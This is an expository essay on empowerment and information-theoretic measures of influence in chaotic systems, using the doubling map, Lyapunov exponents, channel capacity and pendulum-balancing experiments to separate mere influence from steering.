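# Empowerment and Causal Information Flow in Chaotic Systems

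## What are chaos, influence and steering?

A chaotic system, such as the weather, obeys fixed rules, but small differences in its state grow exponentially until they are as large as the system allows. An agent that disturbs such a system even very slightly will therefore affect most of what happens in it later. Information theory, the mathematics of how much one variable reveals about another, offers several measures of such effects. Empowerment is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions could carry into a later state of its surroundings. Transfer entropy and causal information flow measure how much information passes from one process to another. These measures need careful interpretation in a chaotic system, because an agent can change the system's whole future without choosing which future results.

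The best-known image of this difficulty comes from the meteorologist Edward Lorenz, who asked in *Predictability* (1972) whether a butterfly flapping its wings in Brazil could start a tornado in Texas. He began with two propositions to keep the question in proportion. First, if one flap can cause a tornado, so can every other flap of the same wings, the flaps of millions of other butterflies, and the movements of larger animals, including humans. Second, a flap that can cause a tornado can equally well prevent one. Lorenz proposed that over the years such tiny disturbances don't change how often tornadoes occur, and at most change the order of weather events.

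If the butterfly's flap decides whether a storm forms on a given day, the butterfly has *influence*, meaning that a difference in what it does makes a difference to what happens later. It is defensible for a measure of influence to give the butterfly a high score, since the effect is real and large. But reading that score as a sign of power over the weather would be a serious mistake, because the butterfly does no *steering*, which means acting so that the future falls in a chosen target more often than it otherwise would.

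### Sensitive dependence and the Lyapunov exponent

Lorenz had met the effect years earlier, when he reran a forecasting program with numbers copied from a printout. According to Science News' *Born half a century ago, chaos theory languished for years*, the printout gave .506 for a value that had been .506127, and the new forecast came out very different. *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (Lorenz, 1963) explains why this happens. A system that stays within bounds must eventually come very close to a state it has already been in. If close states stayed close, the system would nearly repeat its past from then on. So a bounded system that never settles into repetition must be unstable, meaning that two states that differ imperceptibly may evolve into considerably different ones.

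A system has sensitive dependence on initial conditions when nearby starting values move apart over time. Dubé and Després (2000), in *The Control of Dynamical Systems*, concede that chaos has no universal definition, but offer a working definition, which is deterministic behaviour that is sensitive in this way and never becomes stationary or periodic. Sensitivity alone is not enough, because a quantity that doubles every day without limit is also sensitive but is not chaotic. In a chaotic system, nearby values separate within a bounded space, so the dynamics must fold as well as stretch.

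The Lyapunov exponent measures the stretching. Suppose a rule f takes the state x₀ to x₁, x₁ to x₂, and so on. A tiny difference in x₀ grows by the factor |f′(x₀)| in the first step, where f′ is the slope of f, then by |f′(x₁)| in the next. After n steps the total factor is the product of n slopes. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, and the exponent is the long-run average of its terms:

λ = lim (n → ∞) of (1/n) · [ log₂|f′(x₀)| + log₂|f′(x₁)| + … + log₂|f′(xₙ₋₁)| ]

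With logarithms to base 2, the Lyapunov exponent is measured in bits per step. Small differences double at each step on average if the exponent is 1, and halve if it is −1. *Lyapunov Exponent* (Knill, 2005), a handout for a Harvard course, gives the example of an error of 10⁻¹⁶, about the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic, which reaches order 1 after 53 steps at one bit per step.

Lorenz estimated that small errors in the coarse pattern of the weather double in about three days, and errors in the position of single clouds in hours or less. He thought, with less confidence, that errors in the fine detail also spread into the coarse pattern after a day or so. He left open whether a butterfly could change distant weather, because its influence might spread only through turbulent air and might never cross the equator.

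John D. Cook's short blog post *The other butterfly effect* goes further, claiming that a butterfly's flap usually has no effect, even in a chaotic system, and that a raging bull may have little more long-term effect than a butterfly. Cook offers no evidence, and whether he is right depends on what counts as an effect. This ambiguity is easy to see in a very simple chaotic system.

### The doubling map and mixing

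The doubling map takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it, and drops the whole-number part. Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, and then 0.6 again. Fractions like 0.3 end up in a cycle, but almost all starting points give sequences that never repeat. The map's slope is 2 everywhere except at the jump in the middle, so every term in the sum above is log₂ 2 = 1, and the Lyapunov exponent is exactly one bit per step. Klages (2015), in *Weak chaos, infinite ergodic theory, and anomalous dynamics*, gives it as ln 2, about 0.693, the same rate in natural logarithms.

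In binary, doubling moves the point one place to the right, and dropping the whole-number part deletes the digit now to its left, so 0.1011… becomes 0.011…. As the steps repeat, digits that were at first too deep in the expansion to matter eventually become the leading ones.

The same mechanism produces *mixing*, the loss of memory of the starting state at any fixed resolution. *Eclectic Notes on Uncertainty, Information, and Classical Dynamics* (Chakraborty, 2024) considers many copies of the system, with starting points spread over the interval with a smooth density. After n steps, the density at any point is the average of the original density over 2ⁿ evenly spaced points. As n grows, this average tends to 1 everywhere, whatever the starting density. The covariance between the position now and the position m steps later is (1/12) · 2⁻ᵐ, so ten steps reduce it by a factor of 1,024.

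Knowing the starting point more precisely only delays the loss. A lemma in *One-Dimensional Divergence-Type Jacobi Operators Driven by The Doubling Map* (2026) applies to starting points spread over any subinterval, however short. For a subinterval of width 2⁻²⁰, just under a millionth, and any smooth quantity that averages to zero over the whole interval, the expected value of the quantity after n steps is at most 2²¹⁻ⁿ times its average absolute size. This bound is uninformative for the first 20 steps or so, but by step 41 it is below one millionth of that average size.

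For the doubling map, whether Cook is right depends on what counts as an effect. If an effect is a change in the exact later state, he is wrong, because every small difference doubles at every step until it is large. If it is a change in long-run statistics, he is right, because almost every starting point leads to a trajectory that spends equal time in equal parts of the interval, and a single disturbance only swaps one such trajectory for another. This second result is a theorem for the doubling map, whereas Lorenz could only propose its equivalent for tornadoes.

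Stretching and mixing can happen at different rates. Maps that stretch everywhere are "the simplest examples of systems with exponential loss of statistical memory", according to *Memory loss for time-dependent dynamical systems* (2012). But it is easy to construct maps with a finite Lyapunov exponent whose correlations decay arbitrarily slowly, according to *On the relation between Lyapunov exponents and exponential decay of correlations* (2012). For a class of piecewise linear maps, that paper proves only an upper bound on the decay rate, which is twice the Lyapunov exponent. The exponent alone therefore does not determine how soon a system loses memory of a disturbance. The doubling map is a convenient case because differences grow and correlations shrink by the same factor of 2 per step.

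### Entropy, mutual information and channel capacity

Scoring influence in bits takes three quantities from information theory. The *entropy* of a variable X is the average uncertainty about its value:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a position equally likely to lie in any of 1,024 cells has an entropy of log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. Chakraborty explains the practical meaning of entropy through guessing games. If a value has an entropy of H bits, the best strategy of yes-or-no questions needs on average between H and H + 1 questions to find it.

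The Lyapunov exponent of the doubling map is also an entropy, the rate at which observing the position supplies new information. An observer who notes at each step only whether the position is in the left or the right half reads off the binary digits of the starting point, one per step. For a randomly chosen start, each digit is as unpredictable as a coin toss and supplies one new bit. Klages notes that this rate equals the Lyapunov exponent for one-dimensional maps that stretch everywhere.

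*Mutual information* is how much knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Here H(Y|X) is the average entropy that remains in Y once X is known. Suppose a friend reports the result of a fair coin toss but gets it wrong 11 per cent of the time. The report has 1 bit of entropy, and about 0.5 bit remains for someone who saw the coin, so the mutual information between toss and report is about 0.5 bit.

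*Channel capacity* is the largest mutual information between an input X and an output Y that any choice of input distribution can achieve:

C = max over p(x) of I(X;Y)

The unreliable friend is a channel with a capacity of about 0.5 bit per report. The mutual information between toss and report reaches this capacity when the coin is fair. If the coin has heads on both sides, the mutual information falls to zero because the outcome is certain. The capacity stays the same because it is a property of the channel and does not depend on what is sent.

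### A kick and a later reading

An agent can act on the doubling map only once, at time 0, by adding a kick u, anywhere from 0 up to 2⁻²⁰, to the starting position x₀. Some steps later, an observer reads the first ten binary digits of the position, a resolution of one part in 1,024. This limited resolution is essential to the example. In their review of predictability, *Complexity Characterization of Dynamical Systems Through Predictability*, Cecconi, Falcioni and Vulpiani give special attention to finite resolution and argue that it calls for generalised versions of the standard indicators of chaos.

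At the start, the positions the agent could produce lie in an interval 2⁻²⁰ wide, about a thousandth of the width of one of the observer's cells. Each step doubles the interval's width.

| Step | Width of the range of possible positions | Width in observer's cells |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00000095 | 1/1,024 |
| 5 | 0.0000305 | 1/32 |
| 10 | 0.00098 | 1 |
| 15 | 0.03125 | 32 |
| 19 | 0.5 | 512 |
| 20 | 1 | 1,024 |

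The observer would probably notice nothing for most of the first ten steps. By step 20, the range of possible positions fills the whole interval. After that it wraps over itself, covering the interval twice at step 21 and four times at step 22, so several kicks lead to the same position.

Suppose the system starts at x₀ = 0.3. With no kick, it is at 0.8 after 20 steps. A kick of u is doubled 20 times, so it shifts the final position by 2²⁰ · u, and any whole-number part of the result is dropped because the two ends of the range meet. Half the maximum kick of 2⁻²⁰ adds 0.5, which takes the system to 1.3 and therefore to 0.3. A quarter of the maximum adds 0.25 and takes it to 0.05. The full kick adds exactly 1 and returns it to 0.8.

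### Three agents with the same actuator

Three agents can share this set-up. They act on the system through identical actuators, each of which can deliver any kick in the permitted range.

The *idle agent* never kicks. The *random agent* picks its kick without measuring x₀, and every size is equally likely. The *steering agent* has a target cell. It measures x₀, works out where the system would be at step 20 without a kick, and chooses the kick that makes up the difference. For example, a system that starts at 0.3 would be at 0.8 at step 20. To reach 0.55 in the target cell, it must move forward by 0.75, wrapping around at 1, so the steering agent delivers three quarters of the maximum kick.

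All three have the same *potential* influence. The idle agent doesn't use its influence, but a kick from it would still have put the system somewhere else. Like Lorenz's butterfly, the random agent does use its influence, so the cell the observer finds at step 20 depends on which kick the agent happened to draw.

Over many trials, each with a new starting point drawn evenly from the interval, the system lands in the target cell about once in 1,024 trials with either the idle agent or the random agent, though not in the same trials. The steering agent hits the target every time, provided that it measures x₀ finely enough. If the start is fixed at 0.3, random kicks raise the chance of hitting the cell around 0.55 from zero to 1 in 1,024, but they do the same for every other cell except the one the system would have reached anyway, so the random agent still doesn't choose where the system lands.

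Freeman Dyson and John von Neumann disagreed about whether influence over a chaotic system makes it possible to control it. Dubé and Després recount that von Neumann expected, around 1950, that people would learn to control unstable processes. Dyson argued in his 1985 Gifford Lectures that chaotic motion is in general uncontrollable, because small disturbances lead only to other chaotic motions and never to stable, predictable ones. Both accepted that a small push changes everything afterwards. Dyson's argument fits the random agent well but the steering agent less well. The steering agent also produces only another chaotic motion, but that motion passes through a chosen cell at a chosen time. Still, hitting a target once is a smaller achievement than the lasting stability von Neumann had in mind.

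## How does empowerment score a chaotic system?

The idle agent, the random agent and the steering agent all have the same empowerment, because empowerment depends only on what an agent could do, and the three share one kind of actuator. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed the measure in *Empowerment*. Designers of robots and other adaptive systems normally have to write a new utility function, a rule for ranking situations, for every machine and every task. They wanted one function for all of these, so they looked for what good situations have in common. A bacterium surrounded by sugar, a high-ranking chimpanzee and a person with money in the bank all have more options than their rivals. In the board game Othello, a player with more legal moves is usually better off.

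### The definition

Simply counting an agent's actions would measure this badly, since a hundred actions may all have the same result. Klyubin and colleagues therefore treated the agent's actions as the input to a channel and its later sensor reading as the output, and defined empowerment as the capacity of that channel:

E = max over p(a) of I(A;S)

Here A is a sequence of n actions and S is the sensor reading after the last of them. The agent fixes the whole sequence at the start and does not react to what happens along the way, so this is a measure of open-loop control.

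In a world without randomness, the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of different sensor readings the agent can bring about. A companion paper, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005), gives the example of an agent on an endless grid that can stay put or move one cell at a time. After five steps it can be in any of 61 cells, so its five-step empowerment is log₂ 61, or about 5.93 bits. If there is a box nearby that the agent can push, the score rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can also choose where the box ends up. If the agent's sensor does not register the box, the score stays at 5.93 bits. Klyubin and his co-authors stress that empowerment is the agent's potential to change the world, which in general differs from the change it actually makes.

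Empowerment usually depends on where the agent starts. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, an introduction to the field, distinguish the value for the current state of the world from an average over all states. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, write the dependence on the starting state x into the formula:

C(x) = max over p(a) of [ H(X′|x) − H(X′|A,x) ]

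Here X′ is the later state. Variety that the agent doesn't cause appears in both entropies, so it cancels. A later paper gives the example of an agent watching television static, which gains no empowerment from the flicker.

Jung and his co-authors also explain why the definition maximizes over action distributions instead of assuming all actions are equally likely. If 99 of an agent's 100 actions lead to one state and the last leads to another, an agent choosing evenly would almost always end up in the first state, and the mutual information would be only about 0.08 bits. But the agent can choose between two states, and if it takes the last action half the time, the mutual information is 1 bit, which is the capacity.

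In a continuous system with no randomness and a sensor of unlimited resolution, any two actions that lead to different states count as different options, however close those states are. Jung et al. point out that empowerment would then take its maximum value nearly everywhere, so they add a little noise to represent limited resolution. In the doubling map, limiting the observer to ten binary digits serves the same purpose.

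### The doubling map without noise

If the agent kicking the doubling map knows the starting point x₀ exactly, and nothing else disturbs the motion, each kick leads to one definite cell. The agent's empowerment is then the logarithm of the number of cells it can reach, as on the grid. From x₀ = 0.3, the count goes as follows.

| Step | Cells within reach | Empowerment in bits | Precision needed to hit a chosen cell |
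|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 0 | – |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 2⁻²⁰ |
| 12 | 5 | 2.32 | 2⁻²² |
| 15 | 33 | 5.04 | 2⁻²⁵ |
| 19 | 513 | 9.00 | 2⁻²⁹ |
| 20 | 1,024 | 10 | 2⁻³⁰ |
| 30 | 1,024 | 10 | 2⁻⁴⁰ |
| 43 | 1,024 | 10 | 2⁻⁵³ |

Up to step 9, every permitted kick leaves the system in the same cell, so the score is zero. From a few other starting points, the range of possible positions straddles a cell boundary earlier, but the average score over all starting points is still only 1/32 of a bit at step 5. After step 10 the score climbs, soon by almost exactly one bit per step, which is the map's Lyapunov exponent. From step 20 on it stays at 10 bits, the most a reading of ten binary digits can carry.

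By that point the agent can put the system in any cell if it aims precisely enough. Each cell is 2⁻¹⁰ wide, but the intervals at time 0 that lead to it after T doublings are only 2^−(T+10) wide, so the agent must know x₀ and deliver its kick to about that precision. This is about one part in a billion for step 20 and about the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic for step 43. Having many ways to reach each cell helps little. By step 30 the range has wrapped around the interval 1,024 times, so about 1,024 separate windows of kicks lead to any given cell, but each is only 2⁻⁴⁰ wide.

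The score does not reflect this growing difficulty, because the definition assumes that the starting state is known and that the agent can choose among its actions with perfect precision. Ten bits is correct under those assumptions, but not for an agent with a real measuring instrument.

At step 20, the distribution of kicks that achieves the 10 bits is uniform, which is the distribution the random agent uses. The steering agent, starting from 0.3 with a fixed target, delivers the same kick every time, so the mutual information between its kick and the outcome is zero. The two agents still have equal empowerment, because empowerment is the maximum mutual information over all the distributions of kicks they could use.

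### From small pushes to a channel

Counting cells is hopeless for most continuous systems. Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, found an approximation that works for weak agents and connects empowerment to the Lyapunov exponent. They divide time into small steps, over which the state x and the action a follow a rule of this kind:

xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ) + g(xₖ) · aₖ + noise

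The function f describes how the system moves by itself. The control gain g describes how an action enters the state. The action may affect only part of the state, as when a motor turns one joint of an arm.

The calculation begins with the trajectory that the system would follow with no actions and no noise, x̄₀, x̄₁, x̄₂ and so on. A tiny push at step r first enters the state through g. At each later step, the dynamics multiply the resulting displacement by the Jacobian J, a matrix that holds the slope of every component of the next state with respect to every component of the present one. The effect of the push on the state at step s is therefore a product:

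∂xₛ/∂aᵣ = J(x̄ₛ₋₁) · … · J(x̄ᵣ₊₂) · J(x̄ᵣ₊₁) · g(x̄ᵣ)

This is the product of slopes from the definition of the Lyapunov exponent, with matrices in place of single numbers and the control gain at the end. The *sensitivity matrix* F is a grid of these products, one for each pair of action and observed state. When the actions are small, the displacement of the later states is approximately F times the actions, plus noise. Only the displacement is linearized. The reference trajectory still follows the full nonlinear dynamics, so F depends on the starting state.

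A linear channel with Gaussian noise has a known capacity. Any matrix can be split into independent channels, each of which takes one pattern of actions and multiplies it by a fixed factor, called a singular value. With the noise scaled to a variance of 1, the capacity is

C = max of ½ Σ ln(1 + ρᵢσᵢ), where the σᵢ add up to P

P is the total power of the agent's actions, σᵢ is the share that goes into channel i, and ρᵢ measures how strongly that channel amplifies.

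The published paper calls the ρᵢ the singular values of F, but they should be the squares of the singular values. A channel that multiplies an action by s multiplies its variance by s², and the capacity depends on how that variance compares with the noise. *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2020) has the same unsquared formula. A more recent paper by Tiomkin, Nemenman, Polani and Tristan Shah writes the capacity in terms of F Σ Fᵀ, where Σ is the covariance of the actions, and because F appears twice, this gives the squares. The doubling map confirms that the squares are correct. A kick grows by a factor of 2ⁿ in n steps, so the squared version gains one bit per step, which matches the count of cells, while the unsquared version gains only half a bit. When a single channel carries all the power, the error does not change which states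 score highest, because squaring positive numbers preserves their order.

A procedure called water-filling divides the power among the channels. It works like pouring an amount of water P into a tank with an uneven floor. The floor under channel i has height 1/ρᵢ, so it is lower under stronger channels, and the depth of water over each channel is that channel's share of the power. For example, two channels with ρ equal to 4 and 1 have floors at heights of 0.25 and 1. If P is 0.5, the water rises to 0.75 and the strong channel gets all the power. If P is 1, the water rises to 1.125, so the strong channel gets 0.875 and the weak one gets 0.125. The capacity is then about 1.17 bits.

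### Control Lyapunov exponents and growth with the horizon

The sensitivity matrix can relate any sequence of actions to any sequence of later states. Tiomkin and colleagues use this to define *generalized empowerment*, in which the agent acts for some number of steps, waits, and then observes for some number of steps. In ordinary empowerment, the agent acts at every step and observes only the final state.

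If the agent acts only at the first step and observes the whole trajectory that follows, generalized empowerment is related to causal entropic forcing, a proposal by Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer in which an agent acts to maximize the entropy of its possible future trajectories. The version derived from generalized empowerment, which Tiomkin and his co-authors call "kicked", counts only the variety that the agent's first action produces and excludes variety that would have arisen without the agent.

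A third choice pairs one early action with one state in the distant future. If M is the product of matrices that connects them over n steps, then (M Mᵀ)^(1/n) converges as n grows, and the logarithms of its eigenvalues give what the paper calls the *control Lyapunov exponents*. (These logarithms are twice the usual exponents, so the formula needs a factor of ½.) If the agent can push the state in every direction, the control exponents are the system's ordinary Lyapunov exponents. Otherwise they describe only the disturbances that the agent can cause. For example, in a system with two unconnected coordinates, one that follows the doubling map and one that halves at each step, the largest Lyapunov exponent is one bit per step. But an agent that can push only the second coordinate has a control exponent of −1, so its influence dies away even though the system is chaotic.

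Control exponents determine how fast empowerment grows with the horizon. Along a direction with exponent λ, the gain after n steps is about 2^(λn). The capacity of that channel, in bits, is then

½ log₂(1 + 2^(2λn) · σ) ≈ λn + ½ log₂ σ

once the gain is large. Each further step adds λ bits. A direction with a negative exponent has a gain that shrinks towards zero, so it ends up contributing nothing. Water-filling eventually shares the power about equally among the growing directions, which changes the constant but not the rate. In total, empowerment grows by the sum of the positive control exponents at each step.

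Letting the agent keep acting after the first step adds little empowerment, because later pushes have less time to grow. In the doubling map, an agent that spreads its power optimally over all the steps has about 0.2 bits more empowerment than one that uses the same power only at the first step.

The linear formula, however, has no upper limit. For the doubling map, with the power matched to the range of kicks and the noise to the width of a cell, it gives 5 bits at step 15 and 10 bits at step 20, which agree with the count. At step 30 it gives 20 bits, although the observer can distinguish only 1,024 cells, or 10 bits, because the displacements are by then far too large for a linear approximation.

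The growth also depends on where the noise enters. The calculation above has noise only in the final reading, so the noise stays the same size while the kick grows. Noise in the motion itself passes through the same gains as the agent's actions, as Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023) note in an earlier version of the paper with the same title.

### Balancing pendulums

Researchers mostly use empowerment to choose actions. In the experiments of Tiomkin and colleagues, an agent knows the equations of motion but is not explicitly programmed to balance. It computes the empowerment of the state that each permitted action would lead to one small step ahead, and takes the action with the highest result. Then it observes its new state and repeats the process.

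The simplest test was a 1-kilogram, 1-metre pendulum hanging straight down. The motor could apply at most 1 newton metre of torque, about a tenth of what it takes to hold the pendulum horizontal, so the agent could not lift it directly. With a horizon of half a second, the agent swung the pendulum back and forth at full torque until it reached the top after about 13 seconds, then kept it there with very small corrections. Agents that maximized the control Lyapunov exponent or the kicked version of causal entropic forcing reached the top in about 10 seconds.

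A double pendulum, which has a second link hanging from the end of the first, is harder to balance and can move chaotically. Each link weighed 1 kilogram and was 1 metre long, and the motor acted only on the joint between them, with a torque limit of 1. The agent still brought both links from hanging to upright within a 30-second run. In a third test, a 1-kilogram pole swung freely on top of a 10-kilogram cart, and the agent could only push the cart, with a force of at most 1. It also got the pole upright within a 20-second run.

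Earlier work had produced similar behaviour with more computation. Jung and colleagues estimated empowerment by random sampling over every possible sequence of three or five actions. Their agent swung up a pendulum with a stronger motor in nearly the same way as a controller that had computed the fastest route to the top. It also kept a simulated bicycle from falling over for a wide range of starting angles. They brought a double pendulum into a handstand too, but one of the three available actions was a balancing controller they had designed in advance for the handstand position, which was useless elsewhere.

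Gravity explains these results without any appeal to chaos. *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time* (2017) notes that a weak agent can reach fewer states when the pendulum starts at the bottom than when it starts at the top. Gravity pulls the pendulum back after every push at the bottom but carries the push further at the top. For a 1-metre pendulum, a small change in speed at the top moves it about 2.3 times as far in half a second as the same change at the bottom, which increases empowerment by at most 1.2 bits.

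Two other facts make this sensitive position useful. The upright position is an equilibrium, so the pendulum stays there until something disturbs it. Gravity also exerts little torque near the top, so a torque of 1 newton metre can hold this pendulum still anywhere within about 6 degrees of vertical. The agent calculates empowerment from sequences of actions that involve no measurement, but it does measure its state at every step. Without those measurements, it could not correct the small errors that gravity enlarges.

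Salge and colleagues report that a more powerful agent finds a new ridge of high empowerment at the pendulum's lower rest position and stays there instead of swinging up. So the top is a natural goal only for agents within a certain range of strength.

The standard method estimates an agent's empowerment from small random actions around a trajectory on which the agent does nothing, even though the agent will then act. In *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control*, Chung, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that this method failed on a simulated one-legged robot that had fallen over. The robot's empowerment swung wildly and then dropped. When they instead evaluated empowerment around the actions the robot was considering, it got up and settled into a crouch, which gave it more control than standing straight.

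### Systems that are chaotic everywhere

The pendulum experiments work because sensitivity varies from place to place and is greatest at a point where the system can rest. The doubling map has no such peak, because a small kick grows at the same rate from every starting point. Before step 20, scores differ only slightly between starting points, depending on where the cell boundaries fall. From step 20 on, every starting point scores 10 bits, so an agent that maximizes empowerment has no reason to prefer one state to another.

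Position 0 is the map's counterpart to the upright pendulum, since doubling leaves it fixed but moves nearby positions away from it. An agent at 0 has no more empowerment than an agent at 0.3, so maximizing empowerment would not lead an agent to 0, even though someone might well want to hold the system there.

Many chaotic systems stretch more in some regions than in others, and over short horizons the regions that stretch more would score higher. But a region of strong stretching need not contain a point where the system can rest, and a weak agent may be unable to stay in the region for more than a few steps. A longer horizon doesn't help, because once a kick from any state can reach every cell, all states get the same maximum score, as they do in the doubling map.

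There is therefore little reason to expect maximizing empowerment to produce useful behaviour in a system that is chaotic everywhere. The double pendulum is not a counterexample because, although it can move chaotically, the agent succeeded by bringing it to rest at a balance point. Jung and colleagues suggest that smoothness helps local differences in empowerment guide an agent towards a distant good state, but they leave open which properties a system needs for this to work. They also describe all their test problems as survival tasks, in which the agent tries to avoid states where its actions no longer matter, such as when a bicycle has fallen over. Tiomkin and colleagues note that maximizing empowerment might make a system unstable. They do not expect this when the agent's power is limited, but they leave the analysis for later.

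### Several agents at once

Other agents' actions can mask the effect of an agent's own actions on its future state. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) treats each agent's actions as a signal to its own future state and the other agents' actions as interference. The agents take turns water-filling, each holding the others' current choices fixed, until none can do better by changing its choice alone.

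The first test used two pendulums with an elastic tendon between their tips. When one motor was much stronger, its pendulum usually reached the top and held the other down. When the motors were about equally strong, both pendulums could reach the top together. In a simulated flock of 125 agents, the usual rule of aligning with one's neighbours steadily lowered average empowerment, because each agent lost control over its own heading. When the agents instead maximized their own empowerment, they split into two streams moving in opposite directions.

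The same method shows that two agents acting on the doubling map limit each other's empowerment. If agents of equal power each kick the map at time 0, the map enlarges both kicks at the same rate, and the observation noise soon becomes negligible beside the other agent's kick. By the linear formula, each agent's empowerment levels off at ½ log₂ 2, or half a bit, however long the horizon. Either agent alone would reach 10 bits by step 20.

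## Does the high score survive noise and imperfect knowledge?

Random disturbances limit an agent's empowerment in the same way as a second agent's kicks, and few real systems are free of them. A lone agent reaches 10 bits by step 20 only if almost nothing else disturbs the motion, the starting state is known, and the sensor is fine enough to tell the outcomes apart. In a chaotic system, a tiny disturbance or a tiny uncertainty about the starting state can bring the score close to zero.

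### Noise in the motion

*Observation noise* is random error in measuring the state. *Process noise* is random disturbance of the motion, such as gusts of wind. Chaos amplifies these disturbances along with the effects of the agent's actions.

A simple model shows how much this costs. Let z be the system's displacement from the path it would have followed undisturbed, and ignore the wrapping at 1 for now. The agent delivers one kick u at time 0, with variance P, so z₀ = u. At every step the displacement doubles and a fresh random disturbance w arrives, with variance N:

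zₖ₊₁ = 2zₖ + wₖ

After n steps the displacement is

zₙ = 2ⁿu + 2ⁿ⁻¹w₀ + 2ⁿ⁻²w₁ + … + wₙ₋₁

Doubling a quantity quadruples its variance, so the kick contributes 4ⁿP to the variance of zₙ. The disturbances together contribute

N(4ⁿ⁻¹ + 4ⁿ⁻² + … + 1) = N(4ⁿ − 1)/3

For Gaussian noise, the capacity is half the logarithm of one plus the ratio of the two contributions. The ratio tends to 3P/N as n grows, so the capacity levels off at

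C = ½ log₂(1 + 3P/N)

The result no longer depends on the number of steps. The table compares it with the noise-free case for an observer whose readings have a random error 1,024 times the size of a typical kick.

| Step | Bits with no process noise | Bits with N = P | Bits with N = 1,000,000 P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0007 | 0.0007 | 0.000002 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.000002 |
| 12 | 2.04 | 0.91 | 0.000002 |
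| 15 | 5.00 | 1.00 | 0.000002 |
| 20 | 10.00 | 1.00 | 0.000002 |

The growth of one bit per step stops once the amplified process noise outweighs the reading error. Dividing an exact reading of zₙ by 2ⁿ loses no information and gives u + w₀/2 + w₁/4 + …, which is the original kick plus noise with a variance of about N/3. A reading of the final state is therefore never better than a noisy measurement of the kick, however many steps the system has run.

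*Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time* proves a general version for linear systems that are unstable in every direction. With process noise and a perfect sensor, the capacity stays finite however long the horizon, and the proof divides out the growth in the same way. The paper states that sensor error which accumulates over time would drive the capacity to zero. This is true of stable systems but not of unstable ones, because in an unstable system the effect of the agent's actions grows exponentially while the variance of the sensor error grows only linearly.

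The last column of the table describes one butterfly among many. If a million other butterflies flap at every step, independently and as strongly as the agent, their variances add up to N = 1,000,000 P, and the agent's empowerment is about two millionths of a bit. A different flap would still have led to completely different weather if everything else had stayed the same, so the flap has an effect in Lorenz's sense. But nobody could work out from the weather what the agent did without knowing what all the others did, and if "effect" means something that can be detected in this way, John D. Cook's claim that a flap usually has no effect is very nearly right.

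On the doubling map itself, even the plateau doesn't last, because positions wrap around. Suppose the disturbance at each step is Gaussian, with the same variance as a kick drawn evenly from the permitted range. By step 20 the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of one sixth of the interval, and the agent has about 0.54 bits instead of 10. At step 21 it has 0.02 bits, and at step 22 less than a ten-millionth of a bit, because the noise has spread the possible positions almost evenly over the interval, whatever the kick.

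### An unknown starting state

Not knowing the starting state similarly lowers the score, even without noise. Suppose x₀ is equally likely to be anywhere in the interval, and neither the agent nor the observer has measured it. Adding a kick u to every possible x₀ only rotates the interval, so x₀ + u is also equally likely to be anywhere, and doubling keeps it that way. The position at every later step therefore has the same distribution for every kick, so it carries no information about the kick. If x₀ is known, the reading at step 20 carries 10 bits of information about the same kick.

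The logical operation exclusive-or behaves in the same way. It takes two bits and returns 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. If one input is a fair coin toss that nobody has seen, the output is also a fair coin toss and gives no information about the other input. But anyone who has seen the coin can work out the other input from the output. Cryptographers use this property in the one-time pad, which hides a message by adding a random key to it. In the doubling map, the final position is the sum of a term that depends on x₀ and a term that depends on the kick, wrapped at 1, so x₀ acts as the key and the kick as the message.

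Measuring x₀ helps only if the measurement is fine enough. Suppose it narrows x₀ down to an interval of width 2⁻¹⁵, which is 32 times the whole range of kicks. Even the largest kick shifts this interval by only 1/32 of its width. With probability 31/32, the system therefore ends up somewhere that any kick could have taken it, and even a perfect reading of its position reveals nothing about the kick. In the remaining cases, the reading reveals at most one bit, which happens if the agent chooses only between no kick and the full kick. The score therefore never exceeds 1/32 of a bit. From step 15 on it is exactly zero, because the possible positions are then spread evenly over the whole state space.

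The next table gives the empowerment, in bits, of an agent near 0.3 whose observer reads ten binary digits.

| Step | x₀ known exactly | x₀ known to within 2⁻²⁵ | x₀ known to within 2⁻¹⁵ | x₀ unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | at most 1/32 | 0 |
| 15 | 5.04 | about 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 22 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With x₀ known to within 2⁻²⁵, the score rises to 5 bits and stays there for a while. After step 20 it falls by one bit per step, because the range of the kick already fills the interval while the error in x₀ keeps doubling. At step 20, knowing the first 20 binary digits of x₀ adds nothing to the score, and each of the next ten digits adds one bit. With every further step of delay, one more initial digit adds nothing.

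### Whose knowledge should count

The usual definition of empowerment takes the starting state x₀ as given, without specifying who has to know it. At step 20 of the doubling map, the kick carries 10 bits if the agent and the observer both know x₀, and none if neither does.

If only the observer knows x₀, the result is again 10 bits. The random agent kicks blindly, but the observer can work out from the final cell which of 1,024 narrow ranges the kick came from. If only the agent knows x₀, it can act as the steering agent does and put the system in whichever cell it has picked. The observer can then read the agent's choice from the final cell. This also gives 10 bits, but the information is now about the agent's choice of target and not the kick alone. A score of 10 bits can therefore mean either that an observer can trace the kick's effect afterwards or that the agent has complete control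 over the final cell.

A score for steering should therefore use what the agent knows when it acts. The observer's knowledge matters for tracing an outcome back to an action. A modeller who puts the exact x₀ into the formula learns how strongly the outcome depends on the action, but not whether anyone could use that dependence.

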